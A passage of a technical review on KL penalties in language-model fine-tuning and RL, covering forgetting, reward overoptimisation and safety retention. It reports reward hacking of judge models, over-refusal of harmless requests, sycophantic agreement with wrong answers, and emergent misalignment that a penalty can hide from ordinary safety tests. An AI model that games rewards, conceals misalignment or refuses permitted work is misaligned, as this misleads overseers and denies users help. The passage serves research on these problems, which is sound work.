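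New facts may be harder to add without losing old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) froze different parts of a model while training it on facts that were new to it. Models that learned more of the new facts also forgot more old ones, whichever part was trained. Training the whole model lowered accuracy on the old facts by 15 percentage points. In these experiments, freezing parts of the model reduced forgetting by reducing how much it learned.

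### Measuring the penalty on other prompts

The penalties in the last table all measured divergence on the new task's prompts. Developers can instead measure it on other prompts, as they do with KL penalties on replayed text.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on one of the harmful tasks, giving bad medical advice, and used a KL penalty to preserve behaviour in other domains. The models learned to give the bad advice but didn't respond harmfully to general questions. Kaczér and colleagues' penalty on the training data itself also prevented harmful responses to general questions, but it reduced learning of the bad advice by about a third.

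*Selective Generalization* likewise reports that a KL penalty on separate alignment data beat more sophisticated methods, and that simply adding such data to the training mix wasn't enough to prevent misalignment. Even with the penalty on separate data, there was a consistent trade-off between new capabilities and alignment.

A penalty on old data can also be much stronger without preventing learning. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, the KL penalty on replayed text had a coefficient of 10, a hundred times the value at which OpSwap failed, and the model still learned the new task. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, because the replay penalty used forward KL, but the choice of prompts evidently matters a lot.

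### Which tasks suffer

A penalty on the new task's prompts interferes most with learning when the right response contradicts something the reference confidently predicts. Swapped operators are an extreme case. More ordinary cases might be a company that gives a common abbreviation its own meaning, or a law that has changed since pretraining. The penalty interferes less when the model can already produce the right response and training mainly makes that response more frequent, as in the RL runs on school mathematics.

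The untrained model scored zero on both Faroese and the first set of swapped operators, yet the penalised model learned only one of them, so a low starting score doesn't reliably show that the penalty will block learning. The probabilities the reference model assigns to individual tokens in the new examples are probably a better guide, and developers can compute them before training. If many essential tokens are extremely unlikely, a much weaker penalty or one measured on other prompts is safer.

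## Does the penalty pay for itself when the reward is unreliable?

Most of the losses in the last section came from supervised training, where the data contain the right answer. In RL, the model learns from a score that may be wrong. A penalty that slows learning could still be worth having if it stops reward hacking, in which a model raises a faulty score without getting better at the task.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the KL penalty by the risk that a policy will exploit a reward model's errors. How much the penalty helps depends on where those errors are. For example, a reward model trained on pairs of answers up to a page long, in which the longer one was usually better, may still favour length at ten pages, where people would disagree. The penalty discourages ten-page answers if the reference model seldom writes them. Staying close to the reference model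 matters less when the reward comes from a program that compares a final number with the right answer, because the program is just as accurate on a bizarre solution as on an ordinary one.

*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes the choice of reward in similar terms. Rules are precise but cover only what can be written as a rule. Reward models that output only a score give a steady signal but are easier to hack. According to the report, language models acting as judges are harder to exploit but noisier.

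### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained policies against the smaller models. Ackermann and colleagues later used the same set-up for their reset experiments.

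The learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. They called this overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b·log d) for RL, and

R(d) = d · (a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling,

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. Setting the slope to zero puts the RL peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). By the same formula, all the improvement is gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. With best-of-N sampling it is gone at four times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still held at N = 60,000, about 10 nats.

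Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A policy five times as large started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Random error alone can't explain the fall in quality. If the measured reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, then half of any gain in measured reward is real. Quality would improve more slowly than measured reward but never decline. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses outside the reward model's training range, such as the ten-page answers above.

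They also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence from the initial policy, the penalty raised the learned reward but left the gold score unchanged. Its only effect on the gold score was to make it level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would. They left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

If that holds generally, a developer who can measure true quality during training can stop in time and doesn't need the penalty. Without that measurement, a suitable β gives some protection by limiting how far the policy moves from the reference model, but choosing β requires some idea of where true quality peaks.

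Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their RL method, PPO, also keeps each update from moving the model far from a recent policy, which slows drift from the original. They didn't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

Their formula suggests that collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model as the policy moves would also help. If developers do this k times, and a and b stay the same, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k. They didn't test this prediction, which comes from the fitted curve.

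*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern without a separate reward model. The RL formula also fitted DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. DPO's loss already includes a reference model, so including one is not enough to prevent overoptimisation. Correcting for response length didn't remove the problem either.

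### The same problems with a rule and with a judge

Ackermann and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the penalty's value depends on the reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using GRPO. In some runs, a rule checked the final answer. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model was given the problem and the correct answer, and scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5. Under both systems, a correct answer earned up to 2 points and correct formatting earned up to 3 more.

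The table gives accuracy on test problems, in percent. Its last row is an alternative to the KL penalty, explained below.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| GRPO, gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

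With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points. That difference is probably real, because each of the smaller model's scores is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of about one point or less. The larger model's score fell by half a point, but this comes from a single run and could be chance.

When the judge supplied the reward, training without a penalty left the larger model far worse than before. The penalty prevented this collapse, and the model finished 18 points better than it started. For the smaller model, the penalty's advantage was 3.5 points, less than the standard deviation of the unpenalised runs (3.8). The evidence for a large benefit is therefore a single pair of runs, though the gap of more than 50 points between them is hard to attribute to chance.

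Ackermann and colleagues saw models get undeserved high scores by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge had the correct answer in its prompt. A stronger judge would probably be harder to exploit, and GLM-5's developers may have been thinking of stronger judges.

These accuracies were measured at the end of training. In the smaller model's unpenalised run, accuracy peaked early while the judge's scores kept rising, so a developer with an answer key could have stopped training at the peak. But such a developer would normally use the rule instead of the judge. The penalty is most valuable when the judge is the only measure available, because nobody can then see when accuracy peaks.

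The comparison may slightly understate how well the penalty can work, because Ackermann and colleagues took β = 0.05 from their other experiments without tuning it on GSM8K. A smaller value might have reduced performance less under the rule, and a larger one might have protected the smaller model better from the judge's mistakes.

The way the penalty was computed may also have weakened it. A popular estimate called K3 is r − log r − 1, where r is π_ref/π at a sampled token. It averages to the reverse KL, but when K3 is part of the loss, its gradient weights each token by 1 − r instead of the correct −log r. If a token is a thousand times likelier under the current model than under the reference, K3 gives it a weight of about 1 instead of 6.9. For samples from the current model, K3's average gradient is that of forward KL, which only lightly penalises responses that are unlikely under the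 reference, as hacked responses usually are.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows the difference in Qwen 2.5 7B trained on mathematics. At β = 0.1, every version of the penalty with a correct gradient did better than K3 in the loss, both on mathematics and on other tasks. Ackermann and colleagues put the standard estimate from TRL, a public training library, in the loss, which appears to be the same faulty setup.

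Other experiments on reasoning tasks also suggest that the penalty does little for the trained task when answers can be checked. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty made a relatively small difference to a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five sets of mathematics problems. *APO* (2025) reports a clearer trade-off for a model that handles images as well as text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on visual mathematics for most of the run, but training was less steady and scores on general benchmarks were consistently lower. The penalty can therefore help a model retain general abilities even when the reward is reliable, a benefit that accuracy on GSM8K doesn't measure.

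### Penalising steep rewards instead of distance

Ackermann and colleagues' alternative, gradient regularisation, needs no reference model. It follows from their explanation of why resets help, which is that a reward model's worst errors are often narrow peaks. They maximise

average reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average reward‖²,

where the gradient records how fast the reward changes with each of the model's weights. Each update has four steps.

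1. Sample responses, score them, and compute the gradient of the loss as usual.
2. Move the weights a tiny distance along that gradient and compute the gradient again on the same responses.
3. Subtract the first gradient from the second, divide by the size of the move, and add γ times the result to the first gradient.
4. Restore the weights and update them with the combined gradient.

Suppose the reward has two peaks of equal height, one with a curvature of 1 and the other with a curvature of 100. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, the gradient is 0.1 on the gentle peak and 10 on the sharp one. The penalty is γ times the squared gradient, so it is 0.01γ on the gentle peak and 100γ on the sharp one. At the top of either peak the gradient is zero, so the penalty differs between them only because noisy updates keep pushing the model off the top.

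In the mathematics runs, the second gradient raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

Gradient regularisation had the highest accuracy in all four columns of the GSM8K table. It also did best on AlpacaFarm, where the reward model was trained on the preferences of the judge, GPT-4.1 Nano.

| Win rate on AlpacaFarm, in % | SFT only | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
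|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

All these runs used early stopping, yet those with a KL penalty still scored four to nine points higher than those without one. This is some evidence against Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty only has the same effect as early stopping. It doesn't contradict them outright, because they compared policies at equal KL and the runs in this table weren't matched that way.

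The advantage of gradient regularisation over a KL penalty is less certain. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process, including SFT and reward model training, three times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model, where there was presumably less to hack.

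Ackermann and colleagues leave gradient regularisation out of their main comparison on the Reddit summaries. When they tested the method's design on that task, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a best win rate of 58.4%, compared with 62.2% with a fixed KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. The runs may have differed in length or other settings, so the comparison isn't fair, but it does suggest that gradient regularisation won't always do best. The theory strictly requires drawing new responses for the second gradient, but doing so lowered the best win rate to 53.0%, which they attribute to noisier gradients.

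The theoretical support is also limited. The proof shows that if a policy often produces pairs of similar responses with very different scores, the reward model's error must exceed a certain minimum. Avoiding such pairs lowers that minimum but does not necessarily lower the actual error. Where the reward is flat but wrong, a small gradient would be falsely reassuring.

Another reported benefit of gradient regularisation is protection against reward hacking when a rule determines the reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on harder mathematics without regularisation improved from 11.7% to 15.2% on the most difficult problems in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularisation, it reached 16.2%. The fall doesn't seem to be reward hacking, because it doesn't depend on any wrong answer getting a high score. It looks more like interference between easy and hard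 problems.

Gradient regularisation's main limitation for someone worried about forgetting is that it doesn't penalise distance from the old model. These experiments tested the models only on the tasks they were trained on, so they don't show what else the models lost.

### When extreme errors make the penalty useless

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that a KL penalty can limit the harm from a bad reward when that reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

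Suppose a response from the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³. For some large t, let the policy produce such responses with probability 1/t and otherwise behave as before. The average reward rises by about 1.5, with a KL of 0.08 nats at t = 100 and only 0.002 at t = 10,000. If the extreme scores are errors, nearly all the responses are as good as before, and a few are junk with enormous scores. Larger shifts of the same kind can raise the average reward by any amount with arbitrarily little KL.

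The same shift doesn't work when the reward has a light tail. If the chance of scoring above t were exp(−t), then at t = 100 the shift would raise the average reward by about 1 but add nearly 1 nat of KL divergence from the reference model. A higher threshold wouldn't reduce that divergence.

The earlier formula for the optimal policy also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because it divides by Z, the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference model, and Z is then infinite. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum at any value of β.

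The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training would still have to find one, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL would grow together. The problem also can't arise when rewards are bounded, as they are with a rule that awards 0 or 1 or a judge that gives scores from 1 to 5. Reward hacking doesn't require heavy tails, however, because the judge in the GSM8K runs gave bounded scores and the model still exploited it. But with bounded scores a KL penalty can work, as it did for the larger model.

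Clipping a reward model's scores would bound them, but it can create a new error if some outcomes really do have extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would lose its incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

They also tested two current open reward models for heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Scores for random text also looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a minute fraction of possible sequences, but so far heavy tails seem to be a possible problem for future rewards rather than the cause of today's failures.

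Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality at the optimum grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls towards zero. This is odd support for the penalty, because it implies that a very weak penalty is best.

It is a strong assumption that the reward's error is independent of quality. A reward might be exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. If the noise is large enough, middling responses with large positive errors get the highest scores, and more optimisation never raises quality above the middling range. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues saw, if the reward models Gao and colleagues used were also light-tailed.

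### What developers do

In technical reports from 2025 and 2026, several teams describe dropping the penalty for reasoning tasks. *GLM-4.5* (2025) omits it from RL on mathematics, code and science, where answers can be checked objectively. *GLM-5* also omits it, to speed up improvement. Some of GLM-5's right-or-wrong verdicts came from judge models, so the penalty was dropped even where strict rules didn't determine the reward. *Olmo 3* calls removal common practice and reports that it caused neither over-optimisation nor instability.

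Others keep the penalty but adjust it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. The model's single RL stage combined reasoning and agent tasks, scored by rules, with general tasks, scored by a judge model using criteria written for each prompt. Its developers also corrected the K3 estimate because its faulty gradient could destabilise training. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's team kept a tiny penalty even for checkable tasks, partly to stop the model from overfitting to spurious rewards.

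Accounts differ on whether Kimi K2 uses a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list it among the models that still do, whereas Lambert writes that the recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model.

It is harder to tell whether developers use the penalty for ordinary chat, where the reward usually comes from a learned model or a judge. The GLM reports explain why the penalty was dropped for reasoning, but they don't say whether the general stage used one. They put more emphasis on combining rules, reward models and judges, so that a response that exploits a flaw in one may not score well on the others. GLM-4.5's developers used a mixture like this to train instruction following and saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in about 1,000 steps.

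Developers who drop the penalty can still try to preserve old abilities. In the last stage of GLM-5's training, the model writes responses to prompts from earlier stages, and checkpoints from those stages supply the training signal. For each token, this signal is the log-ratio of the checkpoint's probability to the model's own. The stage therefore reduces the model's reverse KL from the older checkpoints, on prompts chosen to recover their abilities.

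Researchers training agents that use tools over many turns now focus on a different kind of drift, between the model that generates responses and the model being trained. The two often run on slightly different software, and the model may have been updated by the time a long response is finished. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, training was stable below five turns but became less stable beyond ten. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so his team set β to zero.

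Developers now often limit the distance between the model being trained and the version that produced the samples. GLM-5's training, for instance, ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the training and sampling software. This helps keep updates stable, but many small updates can still move a model far from where it started, including towards responses that score well with a judge without being better.

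## Does staying close to a safe model keep it safe?

A fine-tuning stage can make a model less safe even when its data contain nothing harmful. Penalising the model's distance from its earlier version seems a natural safeguard. How well this works depends on which prompts the trainer uses to measure the distance and on how safe the earlier version was.

### What a small distance guarantees

Latif and colleagues show that if a model's average KL divergence from its reference is κ nats on a set of harmful prompts, its share of unsafe responses to those prompts differs from the reference's by at most √(κ/2). This is Pinsker's inequality, which also limits the gain in reward. To guarantee a change of no more than one percentage point, the divergence must be at most 0.0002 nats.

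The guarantee covers only the prompts and surrounding context on which the divergence was measured. When Latif and colleagues used GRPO to train VibeThinker-3B to refuse harmful requests, they put a safety instruction before every training prompt and removed it for the test. The KL penalty therefore applied only to responses written under that instruction. The logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, and the reward on validation prompts rose for the first 150 steps. Without the instruction, 15.3% of the model's responses were unsafe, compared with 15.4% before training. Its score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93% to 88%, mostly because it failed more often to reach a final answer, though the drop narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

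Even on the training prompts, a distance of 0.0019 nats per token is a weak guarantee of safety, because it adds up to 1.5 nats over a typical response of about 790 tokens. At that distance, the formula allows the share of unsafe responses to change by up to 87 percentage points.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a curt refusal 95% of the time and another response 5% of the time, and training swaps the two probabilities. The KL divergence is 2.65 nats whether the other response is a kinder refusal or full compliance. A penalty strong enough to prevent the model from learning to comply would also prevent it from learning to refuse more kindly.

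Measuring the divergence on harmful prompts is more informative. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless training examples by how much they threaten safety. Models trained on low-risk examples stayed very close to the original in KL divergence on a set of harmful prompts. Training on the riskiest 1,000 examples led to harmful answers across several subjects, although none of those examples was openly malicious.

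### Safety after training on harmless tasks

Alssum and colleagues compared a wide range of safeguards under the same conditions. They safety-trained Llama 2 7B themselves, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, classifying film reviews or writing Python. A judge model scored Llama's answers to three sets of harmful prompts. The table gives, as percentages, the attack success rate (the share of those prompts that Llama complied with) and the score on the new task.

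| Method | Attack success, maths | Maths score | Attack success, reviews | Reviews score | Attack success, code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
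| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

After plain fine-tuning on arithmetic, the model complied with two thirds of the harmful prompts. Fine-tuning on film reviews did far less damage, perhaps because one-word verdicts teach the model little about answering questions at length.

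On mathematics, elastic weight consolidation preserved the new skill but lost much of the safety. On code, it preserved most of the safety, but the task score fell from 20.7% to 8.5% (from 34 solved problems to 14). The same penalty strength may be too weak for one task and too strong for another, and a company that fine-tunes models for customers can't easily adjust it for each customer.

The methods that stored safety examples did best. Refresh learning, which replays them and deliberately unlearns a little before each update, had the lowest attack success rates, but its score on film reviews fell by eight points. Dark experience replay and A-GEM kept attack success below 2% on every task and lowered the task score by at most three points.

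This version of learning without forgetting penalised the squared distance between the new and old models' last hidden states, measured on the customer's own data. It cut attack success after mathematics training from 66.0% to 2.7%, even though the training included no harmful prompts. Closeness on ordinary prompts can evidently carry over to harmful ones, probably because the model uses the same weights for both. However, the method also lowered the mathematics score by 4.4 points, more than any other method in the table, so some of the protection may have come from learning less.

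That success may be hard to repeat. Kaczér and colleagues tested a similar penalty on internal activations, and it did nothing to prevent emergent misalignment.

### When some of the data is harmful

Customers can also upload harmful examples, deliberately or not. Alssum and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with such examples, keeping the total the same. They added a comparison with Lisa, an earlier method that alternates between the new data and safety data while pulling the weights towards the safety-trained model.

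| Attack success after mathematics, in % | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

Learning without forgetting collapses very abruptly between 10% and 20% harmful data, and the 10% figure is somewhat suspect. For all three tasks, the paper reports the same attack success rates for this method with 10% harmful data as with none (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%), which could be a copying error. However, the method also protected two other models trained on mathematics with 10% harmful data, though less well. It lowered attack success from 83.7% to 12.5% on Mistral 7B and from 78.8% to 11.1% on Gemma 2B. Mistral's mathematics score also fell from 49.8% to 36.6%, whereas dark experience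 replay kept it at 48.2%.

The harmful prompts were part of the data on which the penalty was measured, so measuring it in the wrong place can't explain why it failed at 20%. More likely, the training examples outweighed it. Alssum and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model has trouble imitating its teacher on data very unlike the teacher's own.

A-GEM had the same problem, but less severely. With 10% harmful data in the fine-tuning set, the attack success rate rose to 16.6% after training on mathematics and 15.0% after training on film reviews. A harmful dataset conflicts with the stored safety examples at almost every step, and A-GEM's corrections work poorly when the conflict is that constant.

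Replay kept attack success low and needed very little data. With 10% harmful examples, cutting the number of stored safety examples from 250 to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

These models are small and old by current standards. Llama 2 came out in 2023, none of the three has more than 7 billion parameters, and Alssum and colleagues used 10,000 examples for the safety training. Commercial chat models go through much more extensive safety training. The ranking of methods may carry over to them, but there is little reason to expect that the percentages will.

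### The cost in refused requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, so attack success rates are of little use without a measure of over-refusal. With 10% harmful data, Lisa's models refused between 8.5% and 23.5% of harmless requests, depending on the task, which is somewhat worse overall than dark experience replay. Models trained with learning without forgetting refused very few harmless requests, which would make the method the best compromise if its reported attack success rates are right. If those rates are too low, the models may simply have complied with more requests of all kinds, including harmful ones, as plain SFT models did.

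The Alssum results did not show whether stored refusals make a model overcautious or only preserve caution it already had. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, adding the same 500 stored examples to each task's 5,000 examples. In some runs they trained the model on the stored answers, and in others they trained it only to match the original model's logits on them.

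| Change from the original Mistral model, in points | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the stored answers | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| Matching the original logits | −5.4 | +5.1 |

Llama showed the same asymmetry. Training on refusals therefore caused a lot of over-refusal, even though 150 of the 500 stored examples were harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Dark experience replay matches logits, so the over-refusal that Alssum and colleagues measured probably came mostly from their safety-trained model. Combining training on refusals with logit matching reduced the over-refusal, but on Mistral it also lost some of the safety gain.

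Matching the logits is a fairly pure way of staying close to the original model, and it worked as intended. But the original Mistral model must have complied with more than half of the harmful prompts, since its compliance rate fell by 51 points, so a copy that stayed close to it was still unsafe.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked a direction in the models' internal activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and helps produce refusals. On Mistral, matching the logits preserved this direction better than training on the stored answers did, but training on the stored answers produced the safer model. Closeness to the safe model's activations therefore predicted safety no better than closeness to its outputs did.

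Safety training that uses only harmful prompts can make a model refuse many more harmless ones. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), such training cut an 8-billion-parameter model's attack success on one set of jailbreaks from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. But it also raised the model's refusal rate from 4.5% to about a third on plain harmless prompts, and from about a fifth to between 74% and 84% on harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks. A 3-billion-parameter model refused even more often.

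Adding harmless examples to the training data can reduce over-refusal, but they have to resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the phrases in harmful training data that a model comes to associate with refusing, then writes harmless requests based on them. For a Llama 2 model, 248 of these requests kept over-refusal much lower than about 22,000 general instructions did, and the model still became safer.

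### Why refusals are easy to overwrite

Arithmetic can undo the refusals, and their wording may be part of the reason. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected Llama 3 8B's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts and found that half began with the same few words. They suggest that the model has learned to attach a stock phrase to a huge range of prompts, with little connection to what each prompt asks.

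One test compared the size of the gradient, or training signal, from several kinds of target response on the same four harmful prompts. It was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, close to the 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence, but only 7.3 for a natural response that explained what was wrong with the particular request. The model was already fairly likely to write such an explanation, so learning it required less change.

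They then trained models to give natural explanations instead of stock refusals, and fine-tuned them further on harmless data.

| Harmful responses, in % | After safety training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, stock refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 |
| Mistral 7B, natural responses | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, stock refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, natural responses | 28.8 | 58.7 |

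Both models ended up safer with natural responses than with stock refusals, but mainly because they started out safer. Qwen's rate of harmful responses rose by 30 percentage points with natural responses, compared with 26 with stock refusals. Mistral responded harmfully to 70% of harmful prompts, so it hardly retained its safety training.

Zhang and colleagues measured how likely the safety-trained model's responses were under the original model, and found that higher likelihood generally went with better retention. If that relationship is causal, staying close to the original model matters most during safety training, before any customer fine-tunes the model.

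### Confining a bad habit to one subject

A KL penalty on other subjects can also stop a narrow change from spreading, as it did for models trained on bad medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used the penalty to find out why models don't learn the narrow habit without it.

According to an earlier write-up of the same project, after ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones. The team first tried mixing in good advice on other subjects. General misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the examples were bad. Eliminating it took about twelve good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

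The KL penalty worked much better. The team generated good and bad advice on other subjects, matched in structure to the medical examples, and penalised divergence from the original chat model on that text. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no harmful answers to the general test questions.

They then compared the narrow solution with the general one in several ways.

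- **Loss for a given size of change.** The team scaled the fine-tuned weights up and down and measured the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, with smaller weights.
- **Resistance to noise.** They mixed random noise into the fine-tuned weights. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level.
- **Training without the penalty.** They took a model that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. It became generally misaligned.

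Oddly, a generally harmful model fits medical data better than one that is harmful only about medicine. The team tentatively suggests that the narrow model must first recognise a question as medical, and that even occasional misses add heavily to cross-entropy loss. Suppose the general model gives each bad-advice token a probability of 0.80, while the narrow model gives 0.85 in 97% of cases but 0.001 in the 3% where it fails to recognise the subject. The narrow model has the higher average probability, 0.82, but its loss is also higher, at 0.36 nats against 0.22. A reasonable objection is that a language model should almost never fail to recognise a medical question. It may simply be easier to learn to give harmful answers on every subject than only on medical ones.

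The results suggest that a penalty can't be relied on as permanent protection. Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no harmful answers to general questions until the team scaled up the fine-tuned weights, which revealed general misalignment. The penalty had hidden the tendency without removing it, and those models would have passed an ordinary safety test. The reversion after training without a penalty also suggests that the protection is temporary, but the team continued with the same harmful data. A later stage on an unrelated subject might have been harmless.

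The generally misaligned model was also about twice as far from the original in KL divergence as the narrowly misaligned one, on both medical and general questions. This may explain why Kaczér and colleagues' penalty reduced harmful answers elsewhere even though it was measured on the harmful training data.

Other evidence is mixed on how fundamental this preference is. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset, and none gave better general alignment at an equal or lower training loss. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is quite sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the good and bad responses turned out to differ in length. When the lengths were matched, this rapid recovery largely disappeared, and models could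 be pushed into misalignment and out again repeatedly.

### Choosing the prompts for the penalty

Soligo and colleagues could generate matched examples on many subjects. A developer more often has a few hundred examples of good behaviour that don't cover every situation. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using such a limited set:

- mixing the examples into the training data, with or without extra weight
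- a KL penalty measured on the examples
- a penalty on changes to the model's internal activations for the examples
- gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that lies along the examples' gradient
- DPO on pairs of good and bad responses
- Safe LoRA, which projects the finished update onto directions associated with safety
- O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles to each other

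The first test trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, harmless answers to try to keep its general behaviour good. The KL penalty and DPO were best at combining good general behaviour with learning the medical task. Simply mixing the examples into the training data made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved it, but the model then learned less of the medical task.

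Surprisingly, the same text worked much better in a KL penalty than as training data. The researchers' explanation is that another source had written the answers, so training on them taught the model that source's habits. The penalty used the text only to compare the new model with the old one. They also thought some of the answers weren't very good, because the set came from preference pairs in which the preferred response only had to be better than the other one.

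The second test involved no harmful data. Gemma 2B learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which users sometimes proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always right, so the model learned to agree, and afterwards it confirmed wrong answers too, even about medicine and capital cities. The researchers used examples of correcting people about capital cities to protect against this. Gradient projection did best, and the KL penalty and the penalty on activations were promising. Results varied a lot between the six training runs of each method, so the ranking is uncertain.

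Protection depended on how closely the examples resembled the behaviour at risk. Only examples of correcting wrong divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong divisors. The same thing happened in an artificial task where Gemma had learned to colour points according to a rule that depended on a trigger word. Reversing the rule for words about positive emotions, such as "happy", reduced Gemma's accuracy on every other kind of word to zero. Adding one food word to the training data restored the rule for that word but did little for the rest. Adding five words from one category restored more, and some of the benefit spread to other categories.

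This sensitivity to the choice of examples may also explain why studies disagree about mixing. Kaczér and colleagues removed most emergent misalignment by making 5% of the data harmless instructions, while Soligo's and Azarbal's teams found mixing inadequate. Azarbal's team got better results with a larger and more varied safety dataset. A KL penalty also needs suitable prompts, but it seems to depend less than mixing does on the quality of the answers.

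### Failures hidden in an average

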